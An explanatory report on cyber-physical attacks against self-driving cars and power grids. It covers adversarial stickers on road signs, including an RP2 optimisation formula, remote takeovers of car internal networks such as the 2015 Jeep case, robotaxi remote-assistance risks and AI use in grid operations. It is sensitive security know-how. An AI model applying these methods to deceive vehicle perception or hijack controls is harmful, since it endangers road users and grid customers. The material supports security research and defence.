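# Cyber-physical attacks on AI-controlled vehicles and power grids

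## What is a cyber-physical attack, and how do vehicles and grids act on data?

A cyber-physical attack uses false data, false signals or unauthorised commands to make a machine do physical harm. Its target is a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car or a power grid, in which computers read sensors and control physical equipment. A successful attack might make a car brake hard on an open road, or it might cut power to a district by opening a circuit breaker. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office systems. NIST, the US standards institute, counts transportation systems as OT alongside industrial control systems.

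Cars and power grids both run a loop of four steps. Sensors turn light, radio waves or voltage into numbers. Software combines the numbers into an estimate of the situation, such as where the lane runs or how much current a line carries. A controller (or a person) decides what to do, and a brake, valve or breaker carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. The controller's only information about the world comes from these measurements, so if they are false, the car or grid can do the wrong thing even when every component works as designed.

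An attacker can enter this loop at three places. The first is the software, where an intruder who controls the computer, or an account with authority over it, can skip the sensing and estimating and order the action directly. The second is the data in transit between sensor, computer and equipment. Altering measurements so that a control system forms a wrong picture of the equipment it controls is called false data injection. The third is the physical signal before it reaches the sensor. An attacker can print a pattern, shine a light or transmit a radio signal without touching the code or the network. Spoofing means getting a sensor to accept a false signal as real. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there.

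Access controls and software updates protect the computer, and encryption and authentication protect data in transit. These defenses do little against a false physical signal, such as a tampered road sign, because the data is already misleading when the camera captures it.

### How an automated vehicle drives

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes the usual self-driving design as a chain of modules. Perception finds and classifies the vehicles, pedestrians, lane lines and signs around the car. Localisation works out which lane the car is in and where it is on the road. Tracking links detections over time, so that the system can recognise the same van from one frame to the next and estimate its speed. Prediction extrapolates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns them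 into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error can pass down this chain, but a later module can also filter it out.

Each sensor supplies something the others lack. Only a camera reads colour and text, so the car depends on it for traffic lights and the wording of signs, but a single camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the reflections (an echo from 30 metres away takes about 200 billionths of a second), which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its outlines are coarse, but it keeps working in fog and darkness, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives an object's relative speed. A satellite positioning receiver computes the car's location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, but an ordinary fix can be metres off, which is too inaccurate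 for choosing a lane. Self-driving cars therefore compare what they sense with a detailed map and, as Zhang and colleagues note, rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the vehicle's position.

Neural networks do most of the perception in this design and often the prediction, while the last step, control, usually relies on conventional engineering. Some newer cars replace much of the chain with one large network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Zhang and colleagues' survey excludes these "end-to-end" designs, so its findings about where an error gets through or disappears may not apply to them.

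Who is responsible for watching the road also matters. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) cites the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Driver assistance means Levels 1 and 2, where the car may steer and keep its distance but a person must supervise all the time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions. A supervising driver is a last check on a false reading, if they notice it in time, and a driverless car has no such check. But driverless cars tend to carry more kinds of sensor, while some driver-assistance cars rely almost wholly on cameras, so neither is simply the easier target.

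### How a power grid keeps its balance

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Too little generation makes the grid's frequency fall below its normal 50 or 60 hertz, and too much makes it rise. Several layers of control keep the two balanced, and the fast ones are automatic.

Protective relays are the grid's fastest automatic controls. A relay measures current and voltage at a line or transformer and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, often within a tenth of a second. Plant controllers are the next fastest. When a turbine slows down, its governor admits more steam or water within seconds. Much of the surrounding equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that each run a machine such as a turbine or pump. Automatic frequency control, which engineers usually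 call automatic generation control, coordinates multiple plants. A central computer compares the frequency, and the power crossing the region's borders, with their targets, and every few seconds it signals selected plants to produce a little more or a little less.

The control room is the slowest layer. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the operator's job as collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid, forecasting, scheduling and dispatching power. The evaluation depends on state estimation, which means estimating the condition of the whole grid from many meter readings, some of them missing or wrong. Other programs use the result to check whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator.

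Relays and governors mostly act on measurements from the equipment beside them, but automatic generation control and state estimation depend on readings sent over a communications network. An attacker on that network therefore has more opportunities to interfere with generation control and state estimation.

### How much of the grid AI runs

Conventional automation and human operators still do nearly all real-time control of power grids in 2026. Operators use AI for forecasting, monitoring, sorting information and advice.

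Energy systems have used AI for decades, if the term includes expert systems built from if-then rules, according to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory. For machine learning, the best official outline is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, which together represent seven countries. It sorts AI uses by level of control. Sensors supply data for training models. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. At higher levels, models warn of equipment trouble and predict maintenance needs, and language models mostly stay in the business network. Only the models on PLCs come close to direct control. The agencies also advise owners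 to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and state that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The outline covers potential as well as established uses, across all kinds of infrastructure, so it doesn't show how common these uses are on the grid.

Accounts from individual operators fit the same pattern. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. In the pilot, a language model would help staff check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. A system of this kind was in production by the summer of 2026, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Each night, its AI agents go through more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes,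 flag anomalies and answer questions about procedures. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and has an incentive to present it as advanced, but he still describes it as an assistant to reviewers, with people keeping the final authority.

Relays are even further from using AI. In *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), staff of the Electric Power Research Institute presented a chatbot for grid alarms and an assistant that sets up and runs planning simulations once an engineer has approved the scope. They listed the use of AI to test relays as a current research experiment. If AI does come to influence protection, it may well do so indirectly, by proposing settings that a conventional relay then applies.

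Some evidence suggests that AI does more than advise grid operators. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, which is a physical action. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* contains nearly the same statement. But Stewart and colleagues support theirs with an article on a software vendor's website, and they treat autonomous protection as a high-consequence use that may need conventional fallbacks and manual control. The consultancy Verdantix, in *Market Insight*, also judges that AI remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

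Nobody has a full count of how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the actual extent "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. A month later, an expert said in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is a security problem because such a utility would struggle to tell manipulation from an ordinary mistake.

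Wrong advice can be expensive for a utility. The finance chief of Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that is adopting AI weather forecasts, said that a one-degree error can shift its power needs by about 100 megawatts and that being caught short can cost up to $100,000 an hour, according to Utility Dive. Still, AI has a very different role in grids than in cars. An automated car uses AI at the first step, to interpret the light that reaches its sensors, while most of what an attacker could deceive in a grid today is conventional software or a person reading a screen.

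### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and y is the correct answer. The loss L measures how wrong the model f's answer is for the altered input x + δ. The condition on the right limits the size of the change δ to at most ε. When ε is small for every pixel, a person sees no difference. For a sticker, the limit is on area instead, so the attacker can change the pixels inside a small patch by any amount.

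The simplest way to find such a change is the fast gradient sign method, which Yan and Yin call a milestone. The attacker uses the model's derivatives to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Each shift is tiny, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels and all the shifts are chosen to increase the loss, so their combined effect on the model's answer can be large. Later methods take many small steps instead of one.

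All this assumes exact control over every pixel, which nobody has on a street. A printer reproduces only some colours. From far off, a sign fills a small part of the image and fine detail blurs away. An oblique view squashes the pattern, and sun, shade and the camera's exposure change its brightness. A moving car also takes a series of different pictures. A printed pattern therefore has to work across a range of distances, angles and lighting. Designers search for one that keeps the loss high on average over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The patterns that survive tend to be bold and visible. In Yan and Yin's table of fifty classical attack methods, only EOT and one other are labelled "physical". The other 48 might still work outside a computer, but success on image files is weak evidence that they would work on roads.

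Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its inner workings and can compute the derivatives directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs, which are more useful if they include the model's confidence as well as its final answer. The attacker can also design the attack on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the different, unknown target model. Researchers can fully inspect open-source driving software, but the software in commercial cars is mostly a black box to them, so transfer results are more informative about cars on sale than a white-box success.

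### From a fooled model to a real incident

Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm to the whole system. It helps to sort the evidence into four ordered levels.

In the most basic tests, researchers feed altered images or recorded data to a model. They report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Such a test can show that the model has a weakness, but not whether a real sensor would ever deliver that input.

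At the second level, researchers test a physical sensor by aiming a real signal at it, in a laboratory or outdoors, and checking whether the false reading appears in its output. The result depends on the device, the distance and the light, and a newer version of the same sensor may reject the signal.

The third level of testing covers the whole system. The strongest tests at this level are closed-loop tests, in which the deceived system controls the vehicle or grid, so its mistakes have consequences. A car that misreads a sign in nine frames out of ten may still stop, because one correct reading was enough or because its map contains the sign. An attack that fools a model 90% of the time therefore may not change the vehicle's behavior 90% of the time, and a success rate is of little use unless the reader knows the level at which it was measured. Many closed-loop tests run in simulators, which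 leave out some of the unpredictable conditions of a real road or power plant.

The strongest evidence is a real incident, in which someone attacked working equipment and investigators established what happened. Such an incident proves that the attack was feasible under those conditions. It is weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, because failed attempts may never become known.

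## How have software intrusions changed what a vehicle does?

Researchers have turned the steering wheel of a moving car over the internet, cut another car's transmission during a test drive and disabled its brakes. They did this by sending commands to the steering, transmission and brakes over each car's internal network, not by deceiving cameras or lidars. Many other intrusions reached only the owner's data, the car's location or its door locks, but headlines about "hacked cars" often don't distinguish these from intrusions that affect driving.

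### From the radio to the steering

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that control functions such as braking and power steering. They usually exchange messages over shared wiring called a Controller Area Network (CAN). Pham and Xiong (2020) explain in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* that this network is vulnerable because every message goes to every unit and no part of the message identifies or authenticates the sender. A brake controller therefore can't distinguish a well-formed command sent by the collision-avoidance system from one sent by a hijacked radio.

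To affect the car's motion from a distance, an intruder first has to take over a unit with an outside connection, such as the infotainment system, which runs the touchscreen and radio, or the telematics unit, which links the car to the manufacturer's servers. That unit also needs a path to the network that carries steering and brake commands. The steering or brake controller then has to act on the forged message, which it may not do at some speeds. If any of these conditions isn't met, the intruder may still be able to listen to the passengers or follow the car on a map, but can't drive it.

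Driver-assistance features made the last condition easier to meet. The security researchers Valasek and Miller (2015) point out in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that automatic parking and lane keeping only work if the steering controller accepts commands over the network. A driverless car needs such commands for the whole trip and at every speed, so its controllers can't ignore them when the car is moving fast.

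The two main ways manufacturers can protect the internal network are gateways and message authentication. A gateway sits between parts of the network and passes on only approved messages. It might let the speed reading through to the dashboard but block a steering command from the radio. With message authentication, the sender adds a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code before acting. The code usually also covers a counter, so that an intruder can't record a genuine message and replay it. Some messages in the car that Valasek and Miller studied already carried a counter and a checksum, but a checksum involves no secret, so once they had worked out the formula, they could compute valid checksums themselves.

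Both protections give an intruder more layers to break through, but neither is complete. Authentication fails if the intruder takes over a unit that legitimately holds the key, and a gateway fails if its filter is too loose or the intruder takes over the gateway itself. The French security company Synacktiv took over a Tesla's gateway in 2023, according to the list of the team's contest results in *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS sensors* (Berard, Imbert and Dehors, 2024).

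### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that messages injected into a car's network could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that much physical access could cut a cable instead. A year later, the same groups gained remote access to a car, but did not name the model or publish the details. When Valasek and Miller then controlled a Ford and a Toyota through a physical connection, the industry again objected that the attack required physical access. To answer that objection, they chose an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee as the target for a remote attack.

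The Jeep's radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks, including the one that served the engine, brakes and steering. After taking over the radio, Valasek and Miller had to do more work before they could send messages to those systems. They connected to the car over Sprint's mobile network, so the attack worked on vulnerable cars anywhere in the United States.

They demonstrated it in July 2015, during a test drive for a *Wired* article. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*. The test used a whole vehicle and settled the argument about physical access.

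Valasek and Miller's paper also shows how limited their control was. Disabling the brakes and fully controlling the steering both relied on diagnostic messages, which normally come from a mechanic's equipment. Most of the car's controllers ignored these messages above 5 to 10 miles per hour. This restricted the most dangerous commands to slow driving, though the researchers noted that the restriction is only as reliable as the car's speed reading.

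The Jeep also handled contradictory messages better than the Toyota had. When the Toyota's brake controller received genuine messages not to brake and forged ones to brake, it followed whichever arrived more often. The Jeep's controller instead switched off automatic collision braking, which prevented false braking but left the car without that safety feature. Valasek and Miller had put little effort into this part of the work, so a determined attacker might have achieved more.

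Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, learned of the first flaw in October 2014 and released a patch on 16 July 2015. Three days after *Wired* published its article on 21 July, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack needed and Fiat Chrysler announced a recall. The US government alert *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (CISA, 2015) confirmed that an attacker needed access to Sprint's network. After the block, an attacker had to be close to an unpatched car to attack it. FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said that unauthorised access could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning.

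The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles. About 80% had been repaired by July 2016, a year after the announcement, and almost 99% by July 2017, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Hundreds of thousands of cars therefore spent at least a year without the patch, protected mainly by Sprint's change to its network.

### Flaws found since 2024

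Some of the most widespread recent flaws were in manufacturers' online services, which let owners unlock or locate a car from a phone. In June 2024, researchers found that they could take over these functions in Kia cars if they knew the licence plate. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that this took about 30 seconds. Depending on the model, they could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it remotely, sound the horn and view its cameras. They could also obtain the owner's name, phone number and addresses. The functions did not include steering or braking. Kia fixed the flaws and established that nobody had used them maliciously.

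That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's service that exposed more data. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how the flaw gave access to every customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan. An intruder could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars, and download a year of each car's past locations, accurate to within five metres. Again, the functions did not include steering or braking, though a stalker or thief could do a great deal of harm with the rest. The weakness was in a website for Subaru's employees, whose ordinary duties already gave them broad access to customers' cars and data. Subaru fixed it within 24 hours of the report. A flaw in such a central service can expose a whole fleet at once, but the company can also fix it for every car without visiting each one.

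In the clearest recent demonstration of control over a vehicle's motion, the security company PCAutomotive hacked a Nissan Leaf made in 2020. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the company entered through the infotainment system's Bluetooth connection and kept access over the mobile network. Its researchers could track the car, record conversations inside it, and operate the doors, lights, wipers and mirrors. They also turned the steering wheel while the car was moving. They did not gain control of the accelerator or brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025).

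The Leaf had a gateway, but its weak filtering let commands through to the steering, according to CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf remotely hacked via Bluetooth and DNS attack*. Ten years after the Jeep hack, researchers had again reached a car's steering through its infotainment system, despite a filter meant to stop them. SecurityWeek does not give the car's speed during the steering test, so the danger is hard to compare with the Jeep's. PCAutomotive began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures.

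Pwn2Own is a series of contests that pay researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws. At the 2024 contest in Vancouver, Synacktiv took over a module in a Tesla Model 3. The flaw let a nearby attacker send arbitrary messages on the car's internal network without a password or key, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). This access is serious, but it does not show that the steering or brakes would act on those messages. Tesla fixed the flaw in a software update.

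Entrants in the contest's automotive edition demonstrated 49 new flaws in 2025, according to VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025), and 76 in 2026, for $1,047,000 in prizes, according to Childs's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). The increase may reflect more entrants or different targets as much as weaker products. On the first day in 2026, Synacktiv took over a Tesla's infotainment system through its USB port, but none of the entries Childs lists for that day involved steering or brakes. On the last day, all the targets were infotainment units and electric car chargers, and one team installed the video game *Doom* on a charger. The contests show that connected car equipment still has many exploitable flaws, so a safe design has to assume that an intruder will sometimes get into the infotainment system.

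### What is different in a driverless fleet

A robotaxi has no driver, and Pham and Xiong point out that it may also have no technician at hand to recover it after an attack. It also depends on central services that a private car can do without, including staff who help it remotely. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has about 70 of these remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

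Senator Edward Markey warned in February 2026 that hostile actors might seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). Waymo replies that its assistants advise the car and the onboard software decides what to do. One exception is a US team that can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane. PWS's *Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving* reports that Waymo says it has never used this in commercial service.

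The communication delay fits Waymo's description. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers almost 7 metres during the half-second round trip to a centre abroad, not counting the assistant's reaction time. That makes ordinary remote steering at speed impractical, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who wants a crash. That protection has to come from software in the car that rejects any remote instruction outside permitted limits, even one from a genuine account.

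Even advice within those limits can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect input, according to TechDefused's *Robotaxi companies won't reveal remote operator intervention rates*. The incident involved no hacking, but an intruder using a trusted assistant's account might be able to supply the same kind of false information on purpose.

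There is little independent evidence about these limits. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) investigated seven driverless-vehicle companies and asked about their cybersecurity standards, among other things. Its report relies on the companies' own answers, and they mostly withheld how often their assistants intervene. Such an inquiry can record a company's policy, but only a technical test of the cars and the assistance system could show whether an intruder could get past the limits.

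Software updates create a different risk because the channel used to repair a fleet can also change how every car in it behaves. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit of an unnamed carmaker in which the security company's researchers started from a contractor's public website and reached the servers that manage the connected cars. From there, they could load altered software onto a car's telematics unit, which gave them access to the car's internal network and to systems such as the engine and transmission.

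Kaspersky says an attacker could have shut off the engine or forced a gear change while the car was moving. But it describes this as "potential manipulation" and reports no test on a moving car. Kaspersky sells security products, and outsiders can't easily check its claim because it did not name the manufacturer. The general defence is for the manufacturer to sign each update with a secret key and for the car to refuse any update without a valid signature. An intruder who controls the server but not the key then can't install altered software.

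Shared maps and driving models raise a similar concern. A false lane or speed limit in a map used by a whole fleet could mislead many cars at the same place. A fault or hidden backdoor in a shared driving model could make many cars repeat one mistake. Live sensor data might reveal a false map entry, but a second car running the same model provides little independent check on the first. Operators can reduce the risk by releasing each change to a few vehicles first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

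### Malicious control of moving vehicles

Researchers carried out every case of remote control over a moving car described above. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles had ever happened in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The assurances about Kia and Subaru are more specific, since each concerns a single flaw in a central service, where misuse can leave records on the server.

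Pham and Xiong reviewed 184 papers published between 2000 and 2020 and wrote that no significant cyberattack had hit a publicly deployed programme of connected and automated vehicles. But robotaxi fleets were far smaller then, so this is weak evidence about the risk in 2026. A malicious crash could also be hard to recognise, because investigators would need records from inside the car to tell a forged steering command from a faulty part or a driver's mistake, and an intruder with enough access might be able to erase them.

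## Can stickers and posters fool a car's reading of road signs?

Researchers have used printed patterns to make production cars misread speed limits, miss stop signs and display signs that did not exist. But most patterns that fool a researcher's own model fail on a car, and hiding a real sign from a car seems much harder than making it detect a fake one.

### From academic classifiers to production cars

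Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced the best-known sticker attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). They put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. RP2 searches for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

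The mask M confines the pattern to the sticker areas, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term measures how far the output of the model f is from the attacker's chosen wrong answer y*, averaged over many photographs xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ tilts and scales the pattern to match each photograph.

The stickers fooled one classifier in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away at various angles, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. They fooled a second classifier in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. These tests were on models, under favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers, knew their inner workings and cropped every image around the sign by hand. When they cropped more randomly, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer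 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

The experiment used a phone as the camera, on a car that a person drove at up to 20 mph. Press accounts sometimes overstated the work. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* describes stickers that made an automated car move when it should have stayed still, but the experiment did not use an automated car.

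A classifier only has to name a sign that fills the picture, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this difference as an objection to the RP2 team's attack, using data the team had shared. In response, the team extended the attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They designed a pattern that lowers the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the image until the detector reports no stop sign.

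Outdoors, the detector YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of frames with stickers and in 72.5% with a poster over the whole sign. The poster also worked against a different detector, Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. The attack worked at distances up to 30 feet. A car travelling at 30 mph covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, so the result does not show whether a detector would recognize the sign earlier in the approach.

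Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-reading system. The team, from the car-electronics company Harman, did not know how the car's sign reader worked. To find promising patterns, they showed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a television to a camera and a substitute classifier, then picked a small set to print. They drove the car past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that did nearly always fooled it on every lap.

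That 40% success rate covers only signs that had already passed a strict selection, so we can infer little from it about how often an untested pattern would work. Morgulis and colleagues also counted it as a success when the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute, but as a failure when the car ignored an altered sign.

In 2020, the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that two Teslas from 2016 read it as 85. The misreading made both cars speed up, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. ITPro reported that the same trick failed on newer Teslas. By then, researchers had shown that some production cars were vulnerable, but they had tested too few models to say how common the weakness was.

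### The test of four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first larger comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which results belonged to which model. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, giving five pairings of car and sign.

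The team tested only hiding attacks, and chose the three published ones that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the detector version of RP2, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing", 2019) and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes", 2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original.

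The researchers designed each attack on two different open detectors, which produced six patterns for each kind of sign. They tested the six patterns on five pairings and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs in every run.

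Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall attack success rate on complete sign-recognition systems was therefore 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer from one model to another.

Both successes were against stop signs on the car that recognised both kinds of sign. That car displayed the stickered speed limit signs correctly every time. The attacks' published transfer rates between academic models did not predict which would work. RP2, which had the lowest rate of the three at 18.9%, succeeded once, as did SIB, at 46.1%. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

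The average of 6.67% also describes none of the four cars well, because three resisted every attack, while two of the six patterns reliably hid stop signs from the fourth. Other cars of that model with the same software would probably share the weakness, so an attack that rarely works across the market could still work reliably on one popular model.

### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it disappears from view.

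In a design called spatial memorization, the car stores each sign it detects, along with the sign's location, until it has passed that place, however long this takes. This makes sense for ordinary driving, since a stop sign still applies when a van blocks the view of it.

Spatial memorization also changes what an attacker has to achieve. The RP2 team had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over many frames, so an attack that fooled the car in most frames would succeed. With spatial memorization, a single detection can be enough for the car to register a sign. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

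Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. A fake sign that the car accepts just 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. The gap depends on the number of chances:

| Independent chances to detect | Hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each | Fake sign accepted 10% of the time at each |
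|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same print in the same light from almost the same place, and the same model reads them. Errors therefore tend to come in runs. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, the results would be those in the table's first row, 90% and 10%. The results for a real approach probably fall between that row and the row for ten chances.

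Wang and colleagues' own formula allows for success rates that change with distance. They divide the distance d over which the car can normally detect the sign into n stretches. The hiding attack has a success rate fᵢ in each stretch, and the appearing attack has a rate gᵢ. A car that travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign has d/(vt) chances to do so, which gives

overall success of a hiding attack = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

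overall success of an appearing attack = 1 − ∏ (1 − gᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Because the first formula multiplies the rates, a low rate at one range of distances can sharply reduce a hiding attack's overall success rate. On the model it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but the formula gives an overall success rate of 6.6%. SIB's average was 87.1%, and its overall success rate was 45.1%. When the team tried the three attacks on six other detectors, they succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames, but their overall success rate averaged 12.6%.

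The formula can also reverse which version of an attack looks more successful, as it does for the hiding and appearing versions of SIB. The hiding version was about three times as successful when counted by frames on SIB's own model, but the appearing version was ahead, at 87.6% against 45.1%, when the calculation included memorization. These percentages combine frames filmed outdoors with a simplified account of the car's memory that treats the chances as independent, so they are predictions about cars rather than results from tests on them.

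Memorization can't fully explain why the cars resisted the stickers. One of the four cars did not memorize signs, yet none of the six patterns fooled it. The one car that was fooled did memorize them. Wang and colleagues say only that memorization is a potential major factor. The detectors in these cars must also differ from the academic ones in ways the team couldn't examine without access to the software.

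### How far the commercial test reaches

Three runs per combination is a small sample, since an attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But no combination gave mixed results, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the pattern and the car than on luck. The team did no more runs because three already took over two hours per car, and many more would have meant testing in changing light.

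The low speed probably helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. According to the team's formula, the slower car has about six times as many chances to store the sign. A hiding attack that failed on the roof might therefore work better on a street, unless motion blur or vibration spoiled the pattern.

The attacks were also old, with the newest dating from 2022, and their designers did not have spatial memorization in mind. The low success rate is good evidence of how well those attacks work, but weaker evidence of how well a pattern designed for the car's whole approach to the sign could work.

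Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because they count every car sold by five brands and assume, for four of them, that the one model they tested represents the whole brand.

The team tested four ordinary cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis, and recorded only what the display showed, not whether the car stopped. A driver who is paying attention would still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The announcement by UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the results more loosely, saying that stickers on stop or speed limit signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles". In the test, all 18 combinations with speed limit signs failed. The announcement also quotes Wang as saying that memorization makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop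 sign, but the team based this conclusion on the calculation and had tried only hiding attacks on the cars.

### Newer attacks, and what researchers tested them on

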